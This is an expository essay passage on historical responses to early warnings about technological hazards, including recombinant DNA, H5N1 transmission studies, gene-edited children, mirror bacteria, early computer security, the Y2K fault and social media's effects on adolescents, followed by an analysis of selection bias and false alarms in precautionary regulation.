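A few years of safe work under strict containment could not show whether the experiments themselves were safe, since the containment might have been what prevented harm. The record after 1981 is better evidence because researchers then did most of this work with ordinary precautions. If they carried out a million such experiments without causing an outbreak, the rule of three would put the risk below about three in a million per experiment. That estimate would apply only to similar experiments, not to work with highly dangerous microbes, which still requires strict containment.

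On present evidence, the fear that ordinary cloning experiments would start an epidemic was a false alarm. The response to it did fairly little harm. It led to a seven-month pause, a few years of excessive precautions, and some lost credit for scientists such as Mertz, who held back while others made the discovery. The episode shows that scientists and a funding agency can act on a warning before anyone is harmed. But because the danger turned out to be small, the episode doesn't show that they would have succeeded against a large one.

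### Bird flu in the laboratory

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but very rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published work to make a weapon.

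A committee of the US National Research Council, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, had already given this warning in 2004. It published a list of seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before anyone did them, including making a disease-causing microbe spread more easily. In response, the government set up an advisory board on biosecurity. But the NIH funded both flu studies without sending them to the board first, and the board's members saw the results only when the papers were awaiting publication.

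In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out important details. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to about a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared that spring and summer. Because the viruses already existed, the argument was largely about publication.

US policy has changed repeatedly since. The government introduced a review of risky research in 2012 and paused funding for some of it in 2014, the year of several accidents in federal laboratories. It replaced the pause with a new review process in 2017. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended funding for such dangerous research until officials had written a stricter policy. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) write that events up to 2014 seem to show that scientists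 cannot regulate themselves, but that the first NIH guidelines show self-regulation is feasible.

The two cases differ in what it took to test the fear. In the 1970s, researchers could learn a good deal from weakened bacteria and a virus that infects mice. With H5N1, the most direct way to find out whether the virus could become more contagious was to make a more contagious virus, so an experiment that confirmed the danger would also create it. Review had to come before the experiment to be of much use, as the Fink committee had recommended.

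### The first edited children

Baltimore had kept the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda in 1975, but it soon came up elsewhere. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the NIH committee agreed in 1983 to help with questions about transferring genes into patients. Treating a patient's own cells usually affects only that patient, while changing an embryo can also affect the resulting child's descendants. For this reason, many countries, especially in Europe, had banned changing embryos before a practical method existed.

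CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA that came into use after 2012, was much cheaper and easier to use than earlier ones. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore published an article in *Science* strongly discouraging attempts to make genetically edited children. The technique could cut DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells. That December the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies were somewhat more permissive and accepted that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases.

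In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father from passing it on. Several American scientists had known about his plans but did not make them public. In 2019, after a third child had been born, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

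The warning was early and specific, and almost every expert agreed with it, but it did not stop He Jiankui, an ambitious scientist with access to a fertility clinic. The scientists who met in 2015 could not threaten him with the loss of his grants, as the NIH could with Berg's colleagues. People who knew of his plans also had no obvious authority to report them to.

Still, the warning was not a complete failure. Thousands of laboratories had CRISPR by 2018, yet the only edited children known to exist are those from He's experiment. An outright ban was also easier to define than in 1975. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 article comparing the two debates, points out that research on recombinant DNA is hard to separate from its use because microbes can escape and multiply. An edited embryo cannot become a child unless someone implants it, so a rule against implanting edited embryos still allows most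 research.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made some mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

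In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the same property could make mirror bacteria extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and might respond poorly to reversed ones. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread widely in the environment, with no obvious way to remove them. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop other research on mirror molecules.

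One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped because of the danger. In February 2025 scientists discussed the warning at a meeting at Asilomar to mark 50 years since the original conference. They met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Philanthropic donors have supported such discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

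The harder question at these meetings was how early in the research restrictions should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce new drugs, but it would also be a step toward making a mirror cell. Chemists who work on mirror molecules worry that broad restrictions would block useful and harmless research. But if the restrictions are too narrow, scientists may complete most of the steps before any rule applies, and many laboratories could then take the last one.

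The situation resembles that of 1974 in several ways. Few groups have the necessary skills, although researchers are now testing whether AI systems can help novices in a biology laboratory. Public agencies pay for much of the work, and no company sells a mirror organism. Scientists can safely test parts of the argument, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, but they cannot test all of it without making the organism. The case therefore rests heavily on a prediction from known biology, and further research may show that the danger is smaller than predicted. Since nobody yet depends on mirror bacteria, waiting for that research would sacrifice little.

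### The dates compared

In two of these cases, recombinant DNA and the flu studies, the hazard comes from the research itself, so the date of the first experiment matters more than the date of first use. Pollack objected to recombinant DNA research two years before Cohen and Boyer's experiment and eleven years before the first product. The Fink committee issued its warning seven years before the flu studies became public, but nobody applied it to those studies in time.

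| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 transmission studies | Heritable gene editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1982 (first experiment 1973) | none outside research (first results 2011) | 2018 | none |
| Wide use | 1990s | none | none | none |
| First specific warning | 1971 | 2004 | 2015 | 2024 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | none for ordinary experiments | none from these viruses | none published for the three children | none, since nobody has made one |
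| Effective action | 1974 to 1976 | from 2012, repeatedly revised | before 2015 in many countries, 2021 in China | too early to judge |

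## Computers, the internet and social media

In 1967, when shared computers were still fairly new, an engineer publicly explained how people might break into them. Manufacturers kept building vulnerable machines for decades, and most users learned of the danger from break-ins. Programmers also warned early that many computers would mishandle the year 2000, and organisations repaired the fault just in time. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents.

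### Sharing a computer with strangers

Early computers ran one job at a time, so locking the room protected most of the data. In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, often over telephone lines. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that one of the first such systems had no access controls on data, because people generally meant to share their files with colleagues. A few users discovered by accident how to get around its operating system.

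Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, described the security risks of shared computers at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) went through a typical system part by part. An outsider could tap the lines or pick up the machine's electromagnetic emissions. A programmer and a maintenance engineer could together install a hidden entry point that might go unnoticed for a long time. A skilled user could alter the system's software to reach other people's information.

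This was a specific warning, although Ware assumed that such attacks existed "at least in principle if not in fact". He thought civilian systems would be harder to protect in one respect, because the armed forces could discipline their users, while the customers of a commercial service might answer to no common authority. He also expected owners of private information to pay only for protection against threats they could see, so those who had never noticed an attack would presumably pay for very little.

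The US Defense Department set up a task force on the problem that October, chaired by Ware. Its report, Ware (1970), *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, explained that a system becomes harder to secure as its users gain more freedom to write and run their own programs. The department classified the report as confidential, partly because government staff had worked on it and readers might mistake it for official policy. Most of industry and the civilian agencies could not read it until 1975. However, an IBM employee had served on the task force, so at least one large manufacturer had someone who knew the report's contents.

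In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) also worried about companies that stored personal records for paying clients. He argued that a profit-seeking operator might not know or care how a client used the data. He wanted safeguards in place before these data banks became common, and thought government might have to require them.

### The price of a repair

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and in 1972 it asked a panel of experts how to make this safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that designers had planned for accidents, not attacks, and had thought it unrealistic that anyone would deliberately seize control of a commercial machine. Yet every known team that had tested a system by trying to break into it had succeeded. The panel added that a failed attempt would not have shown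 that a system was safe, since the testers might have missed a flaw.

One manufacturer and its customer had recently tried to repair a large system after such a test. They made more than 250 changes in six months, which took 10 to 15 person-years of work. A second team then broke in within a week. The panel estimated what each approach would cost the owner of a system and a later attacker:

| Approach | Cost to the owner | Cost to an attacker |
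|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | at least $100,000 |
| Redesign the whole system | over $10 million | attack blocked |

Repairing the known flaws would cost the owner $500,000 but add only $5,000 to the attacker's costs, a ratio of 100 to 1. Building a new system looked like better value, although nobody had yet built one that could block every attack.

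The Air Force was already paying for poor security, because it kept separate computers for secret work and cleared staff who would otherwise not have needed it. The panel thought such measures added about 40% to the cost of processing data. Out of a total of $347 million a year, the extra cost was

$347 million − $347 million / 1.4 ≈ $99 million

By comparison, the panel estimated that a secure prototype would cost about $8 million to develop over several years. The figures were rough and came from people recommending the programme, but the prototype would have been worth funding even if the savings had been much smaller.

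The panel also pointed out that customers installed manufacturers' updates without question, so an attacker could get into many machines by hiding a back door in an update. It knew of no such attack. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had used this method to reach thousands of customers of SolarWinds, an American software company.

### Trouble on the early network

The Defense Department's research agency started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969. Four years later Bob Metcalfe, a Xerox researcher who had recently helped invent the Ethernet system for connecting computers, warned Arpanet users that the network was easy to attack. His note, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), gave three reasons. Many people used passwords that were easy to guess, such as their first names. Anyone with the right phone number could dial in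 without giving a name, and people shared the numbers freely. Many users still enjoyed the challenge of breaking into a system.

In the preceding weeks, people had already crashed at least two major computers on the network under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that gave control of a third. Metcalfe suspected there were many more intrusions than anyone knew about.

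### Why the design was kept

At first, trusting users was a reasonable choice. The Arpanet connected researchers who often knew each other and wanted to share programs and results, and strict controls would have made sharing harder. ARPA, the agency that funded the network, was also trying to find out whether such a network could work at all. It left security to the universities and laboratories that owned the computers, assuming they knew best how much they needed.

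The internet had about 200 host computers in 1982, 20,000 by early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989, but there was still no organisation responsible for the whole network, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. An official told the auditors that this decentralisation had given the network the flexibility to grow. That was probably true, but decentralisation also meant that nobody could require a careless university to fix its machines.

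Cost and compatibility made change harder. Customers had written programs for the machines they owned, and a redesigned system might not run those programs. This was the kind of lock-in Arthur modelled. Multics, an operating system planned with security in mind from the 1960s, was eventually installed at only about 80 sites.

Many programmers used Unix, a more convenient system, and kept features they knew were risky. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes one that let people move between computers without retyping a password, even though intruders had often exploited it. Some standard routines in the C programming language also accepted input without checking whether it would fit in the space available. Experienced programmers knew this could let an attacker take over a program, but many existing programs used the routines, and the committee that standardized the language included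 them.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It exploited flaws in common Unix software, guessed passwords and spread between computers that accepted logins from each other without a password. Morris apparently did not mean to cause damage, but the worm infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed down or stopped.

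By five the next morning, programmers at Berkeley had worked out how to slow the worm's spread, and by that evening they had published fixes for the flaws it used. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so the advice reached them late. Most sites had removed the worm within two days. It destroyed no files, but GAO concluded that with a few changes it could have done widespread damage.

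The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet, but the evidence for this is very weak. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, wrote that he was present when someone made up the figure by guessing that the network had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. GAO wrote only that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000, and Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989) gives more precise figures of 6,200 computers and $96 million in losses, but puts the event in the wrong year. It is safer to say that the worm probably infected thousands of computers.

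Specialists had known for years about the weaknesses the worm exploited, although the scale of the attack surprised almost everyone. John Brunner had described a program of this kind in a 1975 novel, and researchers at Xerox had built harmless ones in the late 1970s. Metcalfe had complained about weak passwords fifteen years before the worm, and some sites found that more than half of their passwords were quickly broken. Morris's father had helped write a 1979 study showing how easily people's passwords could be guessed. This record is hard to reconcile with the GW Regulatory Studies Center's explanation for the lack of preparation, which is that nobody had considered such an event plausible.

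The worm drew attention to internet security, and within weeks the Defense Department's research agency had funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and tell people how to respond. In 1990 a court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law that prosecutors had not previously used against a worm, and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

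A response team could help after an attack, but it could not make manufacturers sell safer software. Intruders soon broke into other computers through a flaw that one manufacturer had not fixed. Another manufacturer had a fix available for the same flaw, but some of its customers had not installed it. In July 1989 newspapers were still reporting that the network was vulnerable, including the Los Angeles Times in *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. When Spafford looked back after 15 years, he found that C programmers had since written and discovered hundreds of flaws of the type Morris had used.

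Large companies changed their methods mainly after worse attacks. In 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 machines running Microsoft software. In January 2002, 35 years after Ware's paper, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped much of its work on Windows for several weeks to train programmers and look for flaws. Microsoft's products became harder to attack, but criminals and governments still break into computers regularly, so any date given for effective action on computer security marks only a partial solution.

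### The year 2000 date fault

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had very little memory to work with and often stored years as two digits. A program could then find the age of someone born in 1965 by subtraction, which worked in 1999:

99 − 65 = 34

But in 2000 it would calculate

00 − 65 = −65

The American programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971 about storing years as two digits. Few organisations acted on it, because managers expected to replace their programs long before 2000. Many of the programs stayed in use, and new ones had to read the old files, so programmers kept using two digits.

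Some programs that stored years as two digits failed before 2000. In 1992, a school district in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join a kindergarten class because its computer had read her birth year as 1988 instead of 1888. Later, machines in some shops rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. By the mid-1990s, few specialists doubted that the fault was real, but they disagreed widely about how much damage it would do.

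Adding two digits to every date was the most thorough repair, but it meant changing files as well as programs. Many organisations chose the cheaper method of setting a dividing year. With a dividing year of 20, for example, a program would read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The same fault would return in 2020 unless someone had replaced the program.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, though some of the money paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought anyway.

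Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A US ground station could not process information from several spy satellites for some hours. In Britain, card readers in thousands of shops had failed a few days earlier. More seriously, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It gave more than 150 women wrong results before anyone noticed in May.

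Critics soon argued that most of the Y2K repairs had been unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late or spent comparatively little, yet had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin added that many small businesses and American schools had done almost nothing and were also fine. He thought most organisations should have tested their essential systems and repaired the rest only if they failed.

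Defenders replied that the countries that spent little depended less on computers and benefited from work done elsewhere. When an American company corrected a product, customers in Italy and Russia received the corrected version too. Countries that started late could also use tools others had already paid for and learn from their experience. Small businesses could often manage with pen and paper for a few days, but a large bank whose linked systems all failed in the same week might not have recovered quickly.

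The comparison therefore suggests that people overspent on minor systems more strongly than it suggests that they could have ignored the year 2000 date fault. Programmers found thousands of date errors when they set the clocks on test machines forward to 2000, and some of these errors would have stopped payrolls or corrupted accounts. Nobody knows how much damage the repairs prevented, which is often the case when prevention succeeds.

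Organisations had more reason to act on this warning than on Ware's. They knew the exact date of the failure and could test for it beforehand. A company that did nothing would also suffer most of the damage itself, whereas a company that sold insecure software left much of the damage to its customers. Still, most of the work began about 25 years after Bemer's article, and it was in time only because the fault did little harm before 2000.

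### What critics of social media foresaw

Ware's 1970 warning about personal data is the early warning that best fits later events. In 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with the firm. Facebook had let an outside developer collect the data through a quiz and had not kept track of where it went.

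Early warnings about mental health were less exact. In 1998, before most social media existed, psychologists led by Robert Kraut reported on 73 Pittsburgh households that had recently gone online. People who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers followed up with many of the same people, most of these effects had disappeared. In 2009 the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield warned that social networks might harm children's brains, but other scientists complained that she had little evidence.

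By 2009 Facebook was five years old, and about three-quarters of American teenagers who were online used social networks. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics issued more specific advice on cyberbullying, sexual messages and what it called "Facebook depression". It suggested that adolescents could become depressed by comparing themselves with others or by failing to win acceptance online. Judged by this warning, the risks were recognized only after social networks were widely used.

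Earlier research could not have tested everything, because social media companies kept changing their products. Facebook added its "like" button in 2009, and Instagram began ranking posts by predicted interest in 2016. Researchers studying Facebook in 2004 would have learned little about an app that chose each post to hold a teenager's attention.

### Instagram's own research

Facebook, which owned Instagram and later renamed itself Meta, was well placed to study these changes. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal company documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

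The company replied that the newspaper had left out the more favourable results. On 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Some of the studies were also very small, and people often misjudge what causes their feelings. These were fair reasons not to treat the surveys as proof, but they did less to justify keeping the results from outside researchers, who could have run better studies.

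In November 2025 a court filing by American school districts described a Facebook experiment from 2020. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers, but the company could have corrected for some of this in a larger study.

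### The evidence on adolescents

In a US government survey, 36% of high school girls said in 2011 that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the previous year, and 57% said so in 2021. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame much of the increase on smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers in the same period. Others point out that the pandemic raised the later figure and that the trend differs between countries.

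Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019. They found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The matching correlation is the square root of that share:

√0.004 ≈ 0.06

on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and Twenge objected that this combined social media with television and computer games, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone they found correlations of about 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4% of the variation. Even a small average effect could include serious harm to a minority. But unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online because they are unhappy, and a correlation cannot separate the two. A study at the University of Manchester, which followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, found no sign that heavier use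 of social media led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

Experiments are better at showing cause. In 2018 economists paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and they became slightly happier than a control group. Another team compared American colleges that Facebook had reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened a little after it arrived. Neither study covered younger teenagers or the apps they use now.

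Asking one person to stop may also miss the main effect, because someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid an average of $28 to have most other students at their university give it up along with them. The difference suggests that many users stay because others do.

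A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Earlier that year the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had reviewed similar evidence and found it was not enough to conclude that social media is sufficiently safe for children. These conclusions are compatible because the committee looked for proof of harm, while Murthy looked for proof of safety.

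### Courts and age limits

A 1996 American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Families and states have therefore sued over design features of the apps, such as endless feeds. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $6 million in total. The companies said they would appeal, and thousands of similar claims were pending. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person's injuries, so it does not settle how social media affects adolescents in general.

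For many years the usual minimum age for social media was 13. The limit came from a 1998 American privacy law that required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from younger children. Congress chose the age with data collection in mind, not mental health. Many children lied about their age.

Australia went much further with a law that took effect on 10 December 2025. Large platforms must take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from having an account, and can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't. They had closed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. The closures show that the companies responded, but not that children stopped using the apps or felt better. By early 2026 the governments of Denmark, France, Malaysia and Spain had also announced plans for minimum ages of 15 or 16.

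Several American states have passed age limits or parental consent rules for social media, and judges have blocked some of them for restricting free speech. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce such a law during a legal challenge, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

Australia acted while researchers were still arguing about the harm, as governments did with CFCs. But the chemists who warned about CFCs had described a mechanism that others could test in a laboratory, and spray-can makers had substitutes ready. A ban on teenagers' accounts can also cut some isolated young people off from friends and support they find online. A country that raises its age limit lets researchers study what happens when a whole age group leaves together, which they cannot learn from experiments on individuals.

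### The five dates

| | Security of shared computers | Year 2000 date fault | Social media and adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | early 1960s | 1950s | about 2003 |
| Wide use | 1980s in research, 1990s among the public | 1960s | late 2000s |
| First specific warning | 1967 | 1971 | by 2011 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1972 among specialists, 1988 more widely | mid-1990s | still disputed |
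| Effective action | from 1988, partial | about 1996 to 1999 | age limits from 2025, too early to judge |

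## How general the pattern is

Nuclear power and computer security are two cases in which people acted late on an early warning, and writers on risk have collected dozens more. But historians are more likely to study a technology that did harm than one that only worried people for a while. A long list of disasters that somebody predicted could therefore reflect historians' choice of subjects rather than how societies usually treat warnings.

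### The European Environment Agency's cases

The best-known collection of case studies fills two volumes. The European Environment Agency chose fourteen well-known hazards for the first, published in 2001, including asbestos, benzene and CFCs. Their effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. The agency asked contributors to explain when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the costs and benefits of their action or inaction were, and what later decision-makers could learn.

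For the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency consulted an advisory board, its own scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy for occupational and environmental health, on which topics to cover. The academy's founders included Irving Selikoff and Cesare Maltoni, who had studied the dangers of asbestos and vinyl chloride. Authors now had to answer seven set questions. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) lists some of them, including where the knowledge behind the first warning came from and what societies did with it.

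Nine chapters of the second volume cover past health hazards that governments were slow to control, including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. The editors found "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" in these cases. The first volume's conclusions are a little more cautious. In them, the European Environment Agency reports that people ignored even "loud and late" warnings, but also that no one could have foreseen some of the damaging results of inaction.

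These are careful histories, and outside experts reviewed the 2013 case studies. The agency disclosed that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, as Farman had with the ozone layer. Such authors know the documents well, but they may find the early warnings more convincing than an outsider would.

The questions themselves are a bigger problem, because an author who has to name the first credible warning about a known hazard will keep searching until one turns up. A century of medical reports and factory inspections usually contains one. Nobody has searched as hard for early warnings about harmless technologies such as the zip fastener.

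### Choosing cases by their outcome

Suppose that 100 new technologies come into use and that 10 of them turn out to be harmful. People gave early warnings about 8 of the harmful ones, and also about 30 of the 90 harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| No early warning | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

An official who received all 38 warnings at the time would have found only 8 of them right, or 21%. A historian who studies only the ten disasters will see that people foretold 80% of them but won't see the 30 false alarms, and so may conclude that societies should listen to warnings.

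The historian's figure would be the same even if warnings were worthless. If people had warned about 72 of the harmless technologies instead of 30, they would still have predicted 80% of the disasters, but only 8 of their 80 warnings, or 10%, would have been right. Because 10% of all the technologies were harmful, an official could have done equally well by picking technologies at random.

With the original numbers, warnings are quite useful. A technology with a warning has a 21% chance of being harmful, compared with about 3% (2 in 62) for one without. An agency that investigated all 38 technologies with warnings would catch 8 of the 10 harmful ones, but banning all 38 would also block 30 harmless ones.

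Finding the real proportions would require listing warnings before knowing how they turned out and checking them later. Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, came fairly close. According to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected in 1977. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, whether or not the danger was real. With a generation of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken.

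This is much better than the invented 21%, but the cases had all become public controversies, and weaker warnings may have disappeared before reaching the newspapers. Mazur also found that valid warnings usually looked different from the start. They were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group, while the amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. One exception was Rachel Carson, who wrote *Silent Spring*, her book warning about DDT, as a journalist and a citizen.

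### Alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors did look for cases in which governments had taken precautions against something harmless, and they invited industry representatives to suggest some. Some people recommended a 1998 American booklet with about 25 examples, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, but did not take up an offer to present the strongest half dozen. The booklet has the opposite bias to the European volumes, since its authors chose cases in which they thought the fear was groundless.

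Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked such claims systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false positives. They compared each case with reviews by international bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where there were none. Two of the researchers retold the study for the agency's second volume.

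They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must also give at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how they classified all 88:

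| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false positives was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. New strains had always led to major epidemics, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

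About 40 million people had received the vaccine when reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, halted the programme in December. The disease affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The flu never came back, and lawsuits roughly doubled the government's costs.

Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. By the rule that a precaution is worth taking when p > C/H, and counting only money, vaccination made sense if the chance of a similar pandemic was above

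$135 million / $3,900 million ≈ 3.5%

This assumes the vaccine would have prevented all of the damage and caused none itself. A better criticism is that officials hardly considered the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread. One member of the advisory committee had suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it.

The other three cases did less damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the crop again. In 1977 the United States required cancer warnings on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that apparently does not operate in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for well over a decade after a 1968 review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Only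 saccharin and irradiation involved a technology that regulators wrongly thought dangerous, since flu and crop disease are natural hazards.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. Their results show that the critics' lists were unreliable. But 4 in 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because they started from complaints about regulation rather than a list of regulations. Their strict definition of a false positive also leaves out several kinds of mistake that matter in practice.

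A false alarm can do harm even if it leads to no regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but British vaccination rates fell anyway. McBride wrongly blamed the drug Debendox, sold in America as Bendectin, for birth defects. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits, so pregnant women lost an effective drug that no regulator had banned.

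A warning about a real risk can also be exaggerated. By 1996 an American research programme had found that acid rain harmed some sensitive mountain forests, but that most forests showed no known damage. Hansen and Tickner therefore class acid rain as a real risk. A critic could accept this and still argue that the rules were too strict for a risk of that size.

The 32 undecided cases could also include many false alarms that nobody has been able to confirm as false. Proving that something is harmless takes a great deal of research. Saccharin and irradiated food are among the most heavily tested suspected hazards, which may be why they met the standard.

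Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but objected that the study's criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real. For example, he complained that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and claimed statistical associations as proven causes. He also objected that it counted a risk as real partly because a company had contaminated its own product, probably a reference to the benzene found in Perrier mineral water. On this view, the study found few false positives because its method was unlikely to identify more.

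Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner still count four false alarms, but they concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and say they have made their reasoning open so that others can repeat the exercise. Cox's objection has some merit, because their test for a real risk is that a hazard exists and that people or the environment are exposed to it. Almost any chemical is hazardous at some dose, so passing this test does not show that the actual exposure did harm.

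The dispute was also political. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of much environmental regulation, called the 2013 volume "highly political" in an article on the Cambridge Network's website. The article quoted the agency's director, whose preface begins with inequality and the "adulation of wealth", and objected that the volume treats the safety of genetically modified crops as undecided. The preface does read like a political argument. However, the article wrongly lists the MMR vaccine among the undecided cases, when Hansen and Tickner had reported that the reviews all rejected a link with autism. Hansen and Tickner, in turn, suggest that some industries claim over-regulation as a deliberate strategy, but neither side's motives show whether a particular risk was real.

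### Hindsight

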